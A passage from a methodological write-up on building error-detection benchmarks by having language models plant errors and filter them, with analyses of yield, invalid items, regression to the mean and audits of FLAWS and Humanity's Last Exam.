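|---|---|---|
| Any member misses | 68.5% | 50% |
| A majority misses | 20% | 30% |
| All members miss | 1.5% | 10% |

If the three detectors miss errors independently, the probability that all three miss an error is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.5%. If the weaker detectors also miss every error the strongest one misses, that probability is 10%. The individual detection rates therefore aren't enough to predict the yield, and the researcher has to run all three detectors on the same errors.

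If stronger detectors miss only errors that weaker ones also miss, a rule that keeps an error when any detector misses it gives the same result as filtering with the weakest detector alone. Li and colleagues' hard items were chosen by a rule of this kind. GPT-4o-mini chose wrongly on 87.5% of the fabricated facts among them, so that part of the set consists largely of one weak model's mistakes. The rule can also be lenient when all the detectors are good, if there are enough of them. Seven detectors that each find 95% of errors, and whose misses are unrelated, would together keep about 30% of the errors.

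*M-GATE* calls for slightly more agreement among models. Its checklist tells contributors to submit a sentence only if at least two models fail to detect the grammatical error.

Tang and colleagues used a panel of 21 models to filter 821 pairs of conversations. They removed the pairs that all the models got right or all got wrong, which left 703. They wanted to rank the models, and a pair on which every model gets the same result doesn't help with that. A rule that requires every panel member to miss an error would instead keep exactly the pairs that all 21 models got wrong, which Tang and colleagues consider likely to be mislabelled.

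### The filters in FLAWS

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each wrote errors for *FLAWS*, and each filtered only the errors it had written. Every check by a model used a new instance with no record of writing the error.

1. **Validity prompt.** The model sees the claim, the original and changed text, the explanation and the whole paper. It rejects edits that announce themselves as errors or only point out a weakness that the paper already had.

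2. **Easy-error prompt.** With the same information, the model predicts whether a language model that reviewed the PDF would find the error. It should keep only errors that it expects reviewers to find less than about 20% of the time.

3. **Insertion.** A program discards the error if it finds no close match for the original passage in the paper.

4. **Self-identification.** The model receives the altered paper and learns that someone has tried to break one of its claims, but not which one. It lists up to ten passages with serious errors. If any of them matches an affected passage with a similarity above 0.5, the error goes.

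5. **PDF.** Some altered papers fail to compile into a readable document, and their errors drop out for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

6. **Sampling.** If several errors remain for one paper, the researchers pick one at random.

The percentages in the table show how many errors passed each stage, as a share of those that reached it.

| Stage | Gemini 2.5 Pro errors left | Passed | GPT-5 errors left | Passed |
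|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors written | 4,025 | | 9,154 | |
| Validity prompt | 4,008 | 99.6% | 9,105 | 99.5% |
| Easy-error prompt | 3,373 | 84.2% | 1,722 | 18.9% |
| Insertion | 2,971 | 88.1% | 1,358 | 78.9% |
| Self-identification | 1,560 | 52.5% | 632 | 46.5% |
| PDF | 1,287 | 82.5% | 468 | 74.1% |
| One error per paper | 448 | | 265 | |

After self-identification, 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's were left. The finished set has 713 errors, each in a different altered paper.

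Self-identification is the only filter in which a model searches for the error without knowing where it is. Xi and colleagues ran it once per error because of the cost, and they acknowledge that more runs would have removed a few more errors. The easy-error prompt only asks the model to predict how often reviewers would find the error. Gemini and GPT-5 both passed errors that they expected reviewers to find less than 20% of the time, but Gemini then found 47% of its own in self-identification, and GPT-5 found 53%. The search was easier than the review they had been asked to imagine, because they knew that someone had planted an error. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that they overestimated how well their errors were hidden.

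These figures cannot measure the opposite mistake, because GPT-5 rejected 7,383 of its errors at the easy-error prompt and those errors never reached the search. Some may have been errors that GPT-5 would have missed.

The filters also changed the mix of errors. According to GPT-5's own labels, implementation mistakes, such as a mismatch between a method and the experiment that tests it, made up 24% of its valid errors but only 7% of those left after self-identification. The easy-error prompt alone cut these mistakes from 2,186 to 96. Among Gemini's errors, the share in algorithms and proofs fell from 34% to 24%, mostly because Gemini was good at finding such errors in the search.

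Xi and colleagues looked at some of the discarded errors by hand and saw four common reasons for their removal: the mathematics was trivially wrong, the paper contradicted itself, the altered method could not work, or the change violated a well-known principle of the field.

### Why the two yields differ

Each yield depends on how strictly the model filtered as well as on how subtle the errors were, so the yields of 39% and 7% don't by themselves show that Gemini is much better at writing subtle errors. Suppose two rewriters produced identical pools of 1,000 errors. A detector that finds half of them would leave 500, and one that finds 90% would leave 100, so the yields would differ fivefold even though the errors were the same.

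In *FLAWS*, most of the gap in yield between Gemini and GPT-5 arose at the easy-error prompt. Gemini's pass rate was 4.5 times GPT-5's at that prompt, compared with 1.1 times at both insertion and self-identification. If GPT-5 had matched Gemini's 84.2% pass rate at the easy-error prompt and its later pass rates had stayed the same, its yield would have been about 31%. This calculation shows how much the yield depends on the prediction made at that prompt, although the later rates would probably have changed, since the extra errors might have been easier to find.

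Xi and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the procedure on 100 computer science papers from outside machine learning. About 81% of Gemini's errors and 17% of GPT-5's remained after the easy-error prompt, and 52% and 9% remained after self-identification. GPT-5's high rejection rate is therefore not specific to the original papers. GPT-5 may write errors that are more obvious, or it may label errors as obvious more readily.

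GPT-5 also wrote more errors per paper than Gemini, an average of 14.7 compared with 6.5, because each model wrote one error for every claim it had listed and GPT-5 listed more claims. Some of the additional claims may have been harder to undermine convincingly. GPT-5 wrote far more implementation errors, the type that its easy-error check rejected most often.

Other models later had more trouble with the surviving GPT-5 errors than with Gemini's. Xi and colleagues suggest that the rewriters may have produced different kinds of errors, or that Gemini may have let more easy ones through. Having each model filter both pools would help separate these explanations. If Gemini also passed about 84% of GPT-5's errors at the easy-error prompt, the gap at that stage would come from GPT-5's stricter filtering. If it passed only about 19%, GPT-5's errors would be more obvious than Gemini's, at least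 by both models' classifications.

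## Kept items that contain no real error

A detector can fail to flag an item because the planted error is subtle or because the item contains no error. Suppose a rewriter changes the last line of `n_lists` to `return [list() for _ in range(n)]`. The function still works, since `list()` builds a new empty list on every pass. But the researcher has labelled the answer as wrong, so when a good detector finds no error, the result counts as a miss and the filter keeps the item.

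Invalid items like this one penalise good checkers. A rater loses a point for correctly accepting the function and may gain one for wrongly claiming that the inner lists are shared.

### How a rewrite can fail to be wrong

The altered `n_lists` is a harmless paraphrase. In a research paper, a rewriter can also restate an assumption that is already part of the argument. If the methods section includes the assumption that reviewers bid independently, adding "we assume independent bids" to a later theorem introduces no error.

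Some questions are ambiguous enough that both the original answer and the altered one are acceptable. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason about physics, describes a question about metal fatigue that requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key uses 10 million, but one million is equally standard. A rewriter that replaced one figure with the other would change the result without making it wrong.

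Other edits make the answer false in a way that nobody could discover from the text, such as changing a measurement that nothing else in the paper depends on.

The original answer may also be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of statistical reasoning, found two mistakes in the answer key of a high-school exam. In one, the key listed three sampling methods as "simple random, stratified, convenience", with the first two in the wrong order. A rewriter told to plant an error in that answer could swap those two and so correct it.

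Mistakes already in the original text are a problem even when the rewriter leaves them alone, because a detector gets no credit for reporting them. Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers for *FLAWS* partly to limit this problem.

### How the filter concentrates invalid items

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are invalid. One detector finds 90% of the real errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of the invalid items, which removes five of them. The table compares it with a detector that finds 99% of the real errors and has the same false alarm rate.

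| Set | Real errors | Invalid items | Invalid share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Kept after a detector that finds 90% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| Kept after a detector that finds 99% | 9.5 | 45 | 83% |

When a better detector removes more of the real errors but no more of the invalid items, the invalid share of the kept items rises. By Bayes' rule, that share is v(1 − f) / [v(1 − f) + (1 − v)(1 − d)], where v is the invalid share of the pool before filtering, d is the detection rate on real errors and f is the false alarm rate on invalid items.

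```
invalid share of kept set = v(1 - f) / [v(1 - f) + (1 - v)(1 - d)]
```

The filter multiplies the ratio of invalid items to real errors by (1 - f)/(1 - d), which is 9 for the first detector and 90 for the second. The false alarm rate f matters much less than the detection rate d. If neither detector raised any false alarms, the invalid shares would rise only to 34% and 84%.

Strict keep rules have the same effect as better detectors. Suppose the first detector runs three times independently, and the rule keeps only items it misses every time. About 36 invalid items would survive, along with one real error. Actual pools contain some errors that the detector hardly ever finds, so the result would be less extreme, but the rule would still keep invalid items at a higher rate than real errors.

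A validity check that is good enough for one detector can therefore be too weak for a better one. Suppose experts review the kept items and reject 90% of the invalid ones, along with 5% of the real errors. With the first detector, this leaves about 90 real errors and 4.5 invalid items, so 5% of the remaining items are invalid. With the second, it leaves nine real errors and the same 4.5 invalid items, so 33% are invalid. To bring that down to 5%, the experts would have to reject about 99% of the invalid items.

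Asking for harder items can also raise the invalid share of the pool. *VeRA* (2026), a system that generates new versions of maths competition questions, had experts audit its output. All 220 ordinary variants passed. Of 2,299 candidates produced by making questions harder, 1,733 (75%) passed at first and another 454 passed after repair. Similarly, a rewriter asked for subtler errors may produce more edits that aren't errors.

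### Evidence from filtered language tests

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran a version of AFLite with 18 models as the basis for the filter. They applied it to test items from SNLI and MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied sources. Five crowdworkers had labelled each pair of sentences, and the datasets include only pairs on which at least three of them agreed.

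The stronger the filter's model, the less the workers had agreed about the pairs it kept. The trend was nearly unbroken, even though stronger models did not consistently keep fewer pairs. Whichever model the filter used, the workers had agreed strongly about the pairs it discarded in its first round.

The calculation above predicts this pattern if workers disagree more about mislabelled pairs. But people also disagree about difficult or ambiguous pairs, and Phang and colleagues could not tell which kind the filter had selected. They doubt that combining several models would help, because the filter tended to select low-agreement pairs whichever model they used. They suggest collecting more labels for contested pairs and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of labels. Plain accuracy counts the majority label as correct even when the vote was 3–2.

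In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) had people check test items that had fooled models. They made the items with programs that alter a few words to make a model answer wrongly, while trying to leave the right answer unchanged. One program changed "influenced your life" to "infected your life" in a question, and models no longer recognised that a second question meant the same thing. These edits are invalid if they change the right answer, which is the reverse of planting an error.

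Automatic filters first kept only edits that fooled all three models and changed at most 15% of the words. Five workers then labelled each remaining item, and it stayed only if at least four chose the original label. The table gives averages over five word-changing programs. The first three numeric columns are percentages of all the edits that had fooled a model.

| Task | Reached the workers | Removed for disagreement | Removed for a changed label | Share of checked items removed |
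|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 22.5% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 53% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 19.3% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 71% |
| The same, with text from news and Wikipedia (RTE) | 22.6% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 58% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 17.9% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 70% |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 15.3% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 68% |

In every task, the workers removed more than half of the items they saw. According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the edits were invalid or ambiguous, but that figure includes edits the automatic filters removed.

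Some of the workers' rejections were unrelated to the edits. On unaltered items, individual workers chose the right label 80% to 89% of the time, depending on the task. If their mistakes were independent, the four-vote rule would reject about a tenth to a quarter of unaltered items, well below the 53% to 71% they rejected here.

### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields, and rejected questions that leading models answered correctly. A mistake in the answer key therefore has the same effect as an invalid planted error, because a model that gives the right answer appears to fail and the question stays. Experts reviewed the remaining questions, but they did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if this would take more than five minutes.

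FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, used human experts and its own software to review the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The listed answer to one question, about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that chemists have made only five atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that published tables of the noble gases on Earth leave it out. It blamed the errors on the incentive to write questions that models would fail.

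In response, Phan and colleagues commissioned another review of biology, chemistry and health questions and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The rate rose to 25% when they counted every question on which a single reviewer dissented, a rule they described as close to FutureHouse's. They also argued that 18% is in line with other expert-level tests. The choice of rule accounts for much of the gap between the two audits. Even at 18%, an expert who answered every question correctly could lose nearly a fifth of the marks.

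The problem extends beyond biology and chemistry. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions closely and found 16 with an incorrect or physically impossible answer. The 99 questions required several steps of reasoning and had exact answers, so the rate may differ for the rest of the physics section.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the whole exam, accepting 668 questions without changes, revising 1,143 and classifying the remaining 689 as uncertain. Some revisions fixed only the worked solution or the notation, and many uncertain questions needed expertise that the reviewers lacked. The revised and uncertain questions make up 73% of the exam, but that is not the share of answers that were wrong.

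Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam. On questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. This suggests many of their apparent failures were correct answers, or would have been if the question had made sense. However, Zhai and colleagues also used models to flag suspicious questions and propose repairs, so although experts made the final decisions, the process was more likely to catch mistakes that models disagreed with than mistakes they shared.

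None of these audits covers the questions that models answered correctly, which never entered the exam. The audits therefore can't show how much of the error rate came from the filter and how much was already in the submissions.

### Why the FLAWS audit found so few invalid errors

In *FLAWS*, Xi and colleagues checked the kept errors in 59 papers, each altered by Gemini 2.5 Pro in one version and by GPT-5 in another. They judged 53 of the Gemini errors (90%) and 57 of the GPT-5 errors (97%) valid. In the invalid cases, the edit restated an assumption, reworded a simplification in the paper's problem setup, or pointed out a limitation the paper already had. Because the samples are small, the true invalid rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 21% for Gemini and from under 1% to 12% for GPT-5.

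Two annotators independently judged the errors in a random 29 of these papers and agreed on the validity of every one. They accepted all 29 Gemini errors and 28 of the 29 GPT-5 errors. A reader could not have identified the remaining one from the paper alone. None of the six invalid Gemini errors was in these 29 papers. A random draw would miss all six only about once in 76 tries, so the annotators may have applied a more lenient standard to this subset.

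The invalid rate is low partly because the filter is only modestly strong. When Gemini searched for its own errors, it found only about half of them. If it also raised false alarms on 10% of the invalid items, filtering would have increased the invalid share from about 6% to 10%. For GPT-5, the same calculation gives an increase from about 2% to 3%. If Gemini had found 90% of its real errors instead, about 36% of the kept items would have been invalid.

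A false alarm rate of 10% may be too low for this case, because each model was searching for errors it had written itself. If Gemini mistook a restated assumption for an error while writing it, a new instance of Gemini could easily make the same mistake while searching. The filter would then discard an invalid item for the wrong reason. An unrelated detector would be less likely to share the mistake, so the filter would be more likely to keep the item.

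The strict instructions to the rewriter probably also helped, but the separate validity prompt rejected too few errors to matter much. The annotators may also have been lenient. They were three graduate-level machine learning researchers judging papers from across the field, and they knew which passages the rewriter had changed, so they too could have mistaken a plausible but harmless edit for a real error.

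### Running tests and comparing meanings

For code, a researcher can require that the original answer pass a set of tests and that the altered one fail at least one. This removes harmless paraphrases, but also any real errors that the tests don't catch, which may include the subtlest ones. For example, a test that only prints the result of `n_lists(3)` would not reveal the shared lists.

Tests can also be too strict. If a test requires results in alphabetical order but the question doesn't mention order, a rewrite that changes the order will fail. A reviewer who sees only the question and the code cannot know that this counts as an error.

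Prose has no tests to run, but a language model can check whether the original and altered answers entail each other, meaning that each follows from the other. If they do, they mean the same thing and the item is a paraphrase. Checking only whether the altered answer follows from the original would reject a real omission, because the answer about ACE inhibitors still follows from the original after the warning about pregnancy is removed.

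An entailment check can show that an edit changed the meaning, but not that the new meaning is false. It would approve the switch from 10 million load cycles to one million, as well as an edit that corrected an error in the original. Small edits can also fool the models that do the checking. Two of the five tasks Wang and colleagues used are entailment tasks, and the edits that reached the workers had fooled every model in the filter.

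### Asking experts

When an expert searches an answer in a filtered set and finds no error, the error may be very well hidden or missing. Showing experts the edit and its explanation helps because they can then confirm an error they would never have found by themselves. But a fluent explanation can also persuade an expert that a harmless edit is wrong.

Some audits of ordinary test questions reduce this risk by hiding the official answer at first. *HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models make decisions that fit a given character, used four experts who had not helped to write it. Three of them answered 176 questions without seeing the official answers. All three chose the official answer on 157 questions, and two chose it on the other 19. The fourth expert then compared the official answer to each of those 19 questions with the alternatives, and approved the official answer every time.

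*Physics* (2025), a collection of university-level problems, saved each attempted solution before releasing the official answer, and a separate auditor compared the two. The official answer was kept if the disagreement was about interpretation, convention or approximation. An audit with that rule would not remove the ambiguous question about metal fatigue.

A similar procedure could work for planted errors. The expert would see the original and altered passages in random order, with the edit marked but neither version labelled correct. They would record which one was wrong, or that both were acceptable, then read the explanation and revise the verdict if necessary. This would take longer than a quick approval. The errors that survive a strong filter are likely to take the longest to check, so a five-minute limit like the one for Humanity's Last Exam would be least adequate for them.

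### Keeping the validity check separate from the detector

Some researchers use models' failures to decide which items to check. *Beyond Accuracy* compared models' answers with the keys to its multiple-choice questions and reviewed only the questions that at most one model had answered correctly. This review found the two mistakes in the high-school exam. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of maths questions that at least two of five models had to get wrong, sent the questions that no model could solve back to their authors for another review.

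This focuses the work on the questions most likely to have wrong labels, but it misses a wrong answer that several models share. It also tends to raise scores, because the researchers correct only the mistakes that counted against models. In the Leipzig project, other checks covered every question. Contributors could see one another's questions and solutions, a language model reviewed each submission, and several contributors corrected their own answers after writing out a full solution.

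Experts who check planted errors should not know whether the detector missed an item. With the detector that finds 99% of real errors, 83% of missed items contain no real error, so an expert who knew an item had been missed would have good reason to doubt it. The expert might then reject the few well-hidden errors that the filter was meant to find.

Checking only a sample of the candidate pool is also risky. After the 220 ordinary variants passed their audit, *VeRA* reports that the true error rate could still be as high as 1.4%. If 1.4% of a pool of planted errors were invalid, 56% of the items kept after filtering with the 99% detector would be invalid.

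A researcher who cannot have all 1,000 candidates checked could ask experts to check every kept item and a random sample of the discarded ones, mixed together, without telling them which are which. With the 90% detector, the experts would check 140 kept items plus the sample. Checking the kept items removes most of the invalid ones from the test, and the sample shows how often the detector reported errors that weren't there.

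## Errors missed by chance

A filter can also keep a real error that the detector usually finds. Suppose a critic points out the shared list in `n_lists` four times out of five. If the filter runs the critic only once, the critic has a one in five chance of missing the error, in which case the filter keeps it.

If the researcher keeps only the errors that the detector missed in every run, the detection rate on the kept errors is necessarily zero during filtering. On a retest, when the same detector is run again on the kept errors, it will find some of them. Its detection rate therefore rises even though neither the errors nor the detector has changed.

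This effect is called regression to the mean. When a measurement depends partly on luck, the items with extreme results tend to have had extreme luck. That luck doesn't carry over, so their second results tend to be closer to the average. If a teacher picks the ten pupils with the lowest marks on a spelling test, some will be poor spellers and some will be good spellers who had a bad day. The group's average will usually rise on the next test without any extra teaching.

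### From no effect to full effect

How far the rate rises depends on how much the errors differ in difficulty. If the detector has an 80% chance of finding each error in a pool of 1,000, a single run leaves about 200. These are no harder than the ones it removed, so a retest finds about 80% of them.

In the other pool, the detector always finds 800 of the errors and never finds the other 200. The filter again leaves 200, but the detector finds none of them on a retest. Both pools have a detection rate of 80% and a yield of 20%, so a researcher can't tell from the filtering run which pool they have.

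Real pools probably fall between the two. The beta distribution is convenient for describing them because it covers quantities between 0 and 1, such as the probability p that the detector finds a given error. Two numbers, a and b, set its shape, and its mean is a/(a + b). Under Beta(4,1), the mean is 0.8. About a third of the errors each have more than a 90% chance of being found, and one in 16 has less than a 50% chance.

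The probability of missing an error n times in a row is (1 - p)^n. Multiplying the original distribution by this factor gives the distribution for the kept errors, which is another beta distribution with n added to b.

```
candidate pool:        p^(a-1) × (1-p)^(b-1)
after n misses:        p^(a-1) × (1-p)^(b+n-1)

detection rate on a retest = a / (a + b + n)
```

The table applies this to the Beta(4,1) pool, with a rule that keeps only errors missed in every run.

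| Runs, all misses | Yield | Detection rate on a retest | Candidates needed per kept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 1 |
| 1 | 20% | 67% | 5 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 57% | 15 |
| 3 | 2.9% | 50% | 35 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 40% | 126 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 27% | 1,001 |

Errors that the detector missed once are only slightly harder to find than the pool they came from. The detector misses fewer than 3% of the candidates three times in a row, and it still finds half of those on its next run.

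A lenient rule is even less effective at selecting errors that the detector tends to miss. If the filter keeps every error that the detector missed at least once in three runs, 43% of the pool remains, and the detector finds 70% of those errors on a retest. The detection rate again rises between filtering and the retest, but it starts at 53% rather than zero.

The formula also equals the pool's mean multiplied by (a + b)/(a + b + n). The larger a + b is, the more alike the errors are and the less the filter lowers the retest rate. Beta(40,10) and Beta(0.4,0.1) both have a mean of 80%, but after one miss the retest rate is 78% for Beta(40,10) and 27% for Beta(0.4,0.1).

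### The same bias in a rebuilt image collection

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect in ImageNet-v2, a newer version of a well-known collection of labelled photographs. Image classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNet-v2 than on the original. The team that built it had tried to make the two equally difficult by matching their selection frequencies. An image's selection frequency is the share of human annotators who agree that it shows what its label says.

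About ten annotators judged each photograph, so each frequency was only an estimate. The new photographs came from a pool with many poor matches to their labels, so a high frequency among them was often partly due to luck. The original photographs had already passed a quality check, so their high frequencies were more trustworthy.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, a few of the fair ones will land heads every time. Their count of heads matches that of the rigged coins, so you can tell them apart only by flipping them again.

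Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new judgments from 40 annotators per image. The original team had measured average frequencies of 71% for the old collection and 73% for the new one. Engstrom and colleagues measured 85.2% and 80.7%. They attributed the overall rise to better screening of annotators, but the new collection was now more than four points behind the old one instead of two points ahead. After they corrected for this, the gap in classifier accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to an estimated 3.6.

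Their simplified model of the problem also uses beta distributions. With n annotators per image, the rebuilt collection is a blend of the intended distribution and the unfiltered pool. The pool's share is (a + b)/(a + b + n), the same fraction as in the formula for planted errors. With Beta(4,1) and three runs, this fraction is 5/8, and 5/8 of 80% is the 50% in the table.

### How much detectors vary between runs

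Studies of model judges suggest that most verdicts are stable and a minority are close to a coin flip. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models each judge the same pairs of answers to 29 questions 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The median across questions was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because the disagreement was concentrated in a few questions. For each judge, more than 20% of verdicts went against the majority on eight of the 29 questions.

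These comparisons were deliberately close, with two good answers in each, so the rates may be higher than usual. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, which may have caused some of the changes.

A judge's verdicts tend to change between runs on items where it is uncertain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined a judge called Jev that estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five passes through one set of chemistry answers, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. Every change was on an item with an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Another judge, Luna, judged 82 items twice and gave the same verdict both times on 71 of them.

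A detector can give most candidates the same verdict in every run and still vary a lot in which bugs it reports. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), a bug finder based on a language model examined the same version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times. It gave 93.1% of 8,115 candidates the same verdict in every run. But each run reported between 125 and 147 bugs, while 509 candidates switched between "buggy" and "false positive" at least once. In one group of five vulnerabilities, a typical run reported one, and the ten runs together reported four. A filter that keeps whatever a single run misses would have kept about four of the five, even though other runs reported most of those.

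The share of unstable items also depends on the material. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) put 30 questions from each of several tests to three models, ten times each. On 6.7% of the questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, at least one model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. For a set of hard olympiad mathematics problems, the figure was 70%. Filtering on a single failure would therefore work much better for MMLU-Pro than for the olympiad problems.

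### What happened when models retried filtered items

*FLAWS* provides a partial natural test of whether errors were missed by chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each searched once for the errors it had planted and kept only those it missed. Xi and colleagues later measured how well five models, including these two, found the errors in the finished set, so each of the two had a second chance at errors it had already missed. GPT-5 found 30.9% of its 265 errors and Gemini found 23.4% of its 448.

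These rates are about halfway between zero and the filter's rates, which were about 53% for GPT-5 and 47% for Gemini. They should have matched the filter's if every error had been equally easy to find, and they should have been zero if each model always found or always missed a given error. These results suggest that further runs of the filter would remove a quarter or more of the errors, whereas Xi and colleagues had expected them to remove only a small number.

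But the two searches differed. During filtering, the models read the LaTeX source, the code used to typeset the paper, and the prompt included a hint that someone had tried to break a claim. In the later search they read a PDF and had no such hint, which probably made the errors harder to find. The scoring was looser the second time, though, which would have raised the rates.

The models could name up to ten suspect passages in each search, so this allowance can't explain why the number of finds rose from zero, but it does affect how impressive those finds are.

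| Passages counted | GPT-5 on its own errors | Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own errors |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| First three | 14.7% | 19.0% |
| First six | 23.4% | 23.0% |
| All (up to ten) | 30.9% | 23.4% |

GPT-5 typically listed nine passages and Gemini four, so GPT-5's higher total comes from its longer lists. Gemini was ahead when only the first three passages in each list counted.

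The filter's scoring is a bigger worry because it relied on word similarity alone, which can count an error as missed when the model found it. If the scoring was wrong as often as in the reviews that Xi and colleagues checked by hand, about 29% of GPT-5's kept errors and 22% of Gemini's were ones the model had actually found. That would almost account for the later detection rates, even if chance played no part in the search.

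This is probably an overestimate, because quotations from LaTeX source should match the LaTeX record more closely than quotations from a PDF. Still, the *FLAWS* results can't distinguish variation in the detector's output from mistakes in scoring, because both leave errors in the kept set that the detector can find.

*Humanity's Last Exam* shows a much smaller rebound. Several leading models had to fail each question for it to be included, yet models available before the exam's release scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 13.4% (o3-mini, on the text questions only). Phan and colleagues attribute these scores to noise in the models' output and chose to keep questions that models answered correctly by chance. Guessing could account for part of the scores. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so random guesses on those alone would earn up to 4.8% on the whole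 exam. Most of the questions seem to have been beyond the models of the time, so the exam is close to the extreme where a retest finds nothing.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tests models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture. The researchers ran each new task four times on each of five models and kept it if any of the 20 runs failed. If the runs are independent, this rule would keep 64% of tasks that every model gets right 95% of the time. Eighteen models later answered between 68.7% and 97.8% of the finished set correctly, with one attempt at each task.

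Sixteen of the 18 models were released after the data was collected, so these scores reflect both better models and regression to the mean. But the remaining failures were still partly due to chance. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model could answer four related prompts correctly four times each. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six recorded attempts, and half from prompts that it failed only sometimes.

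### Repeated runs and a retest before publication

More filtering runs remove more of the errors that the detector missed by chance. Later rounds need fewer runs because only the errors missed so far are tested again. For 1,000 candidates from the Beta(4,1) pool, three rounds take 1,000, 200 and about 67 runs. Writing and checking the 1,000 candidates takes more effort than the filtering runs, and only about 29 candidates remain after the third round.

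Extra runs can't bring the retest rate to zero unless the detector is unable to find the errors. The researcher therefore needs to measure the rate with at least one fresh run on the kept set before publishing the set. With 200 kept errors and a rate near 50%, the margin of error is about seven points either way.

If a researcher discards the errors that the retest finds, the retest becomes another round of filtering, and the detector may still find some of the errors that remain. In the Beta(4,1) example, errors left after a fourth miss have a detection rate of 44% on the next run. The published rate has to come from runs that weren't used to select the errors.

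Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching for ImageNet-v2 using five of the original annotators per image and set the others aside. Selection frequencies were two to three points higher among those five than among the annotators held back. A researcher with ten runs of a detector could similarly use five to filter the errors and the other five to measure how often the detector misses them.

Several retests also show whether the kept errors are all moderately hard or a mixture of easy and hard ones. Suppose the detector finds about half of the errors in each retest. If it has a 50% chance of finding each error, it will find about 25% of them both times in two retests. If it has a 90% chance with each error in one half of the set and a 10% chance with each error in the other half, it will find about 41% both times. In that second case, the researcher can identify many of the easy errors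 with a few more retests.

A low retest rate doesn't prove that the errors are well hidden, because the kept set may include items that contain no error. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 candidates contain no error and are never flagged, while the detection rates for the other 950 follow Beta(4,1). After three misses, the kept set has about 27 real errors and the 50 items without one. The detector flags about 18% of this set on a retest, although its detection rate on the real errors is 50%.

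### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At zero, the model always takes the word it rates most likely, which should make its answers identical every time but in practice only makes them more similar. In Yagubyan's study, setting the temperature to zero cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to small differences in how the provider's computers process each request.

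Stable answers make a filter look better than it is. Suppose the critic finds the shared list in `n_lists` four times out of five, but happens to miss it at temperature zero. The critic will then miss it in nearly every repeat, including a retest with the same settings, so the error will look like one the critic can't find.

A small change to the prompt can produce a different answer. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt that asked for the same judgment in different words and with step-by-step instructions, then tried both prompts on ten questions with two judges. The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 question-judge pairs. Some of those changes may be chance, because each majority came from only 20 trials and the majority on a close question can change between runs. But a researcher who only repeats one prompt at temperature zero would not see this variation.

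Repeatable answers aren't necessarily right, either. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which had two small models score each response three times, reports the scores' consistency separately from their agreement with human ratings.

A researcher can run the filter at the detector's usual temperature, or give the detector several differently worded prompts and keep only the errors it misses with all of them. The retest should then use a wording the filter did not use. Otherwise, the kept set may include errors that the detector misses only when the request is worded in one particular way.

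## How difficulty depends on the detector chosen

A retest measures how hard the kept errors are for the detector that did the filtering, but researchers usually want to test other models or human raters. The kept errors may be much harder than the candidate pool for one model or rater and no harder for another, depending on how much each one's misses overlap with those of the filtering detector.

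### A formula for the overlap

Suppose detector A runs once on the pool, and the researcher gives the errors it misses to a second checker, B. P(A) and P(B) are their detection rates on the whole pool. The number of errors B detects in the kept set is the number it detects in the whole pool minus the number that both A and B detect.

```
P(B finds | A misses) = [P(B) - P(both find)] / [1 - P(A)]
```

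If the two checkers' successes were independent, both would find an error with probability P(A) × P(B). The covariance c is the actual probability that both find it minus this product, and substituting c gives a simpler formula.

```
c = P(both find) - P(A) × P(B)

P(B finds | A misses) = P(B) - c / [1 - P(A)]
```

B's detection rate is lower on the kept set than on the pool if c is positive, higher if c is negative, and the same if c is zero, however good A is. The formula also covers a retest, where B is a fresh run of A. For a retest on the Beta(4,1) pool, c is 0.0267, so the detection rate falls from 80% to 0.8 - 0.0267/0.2, or 67%, as in the earlier calculation.

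### How a filter can reverse a ranking

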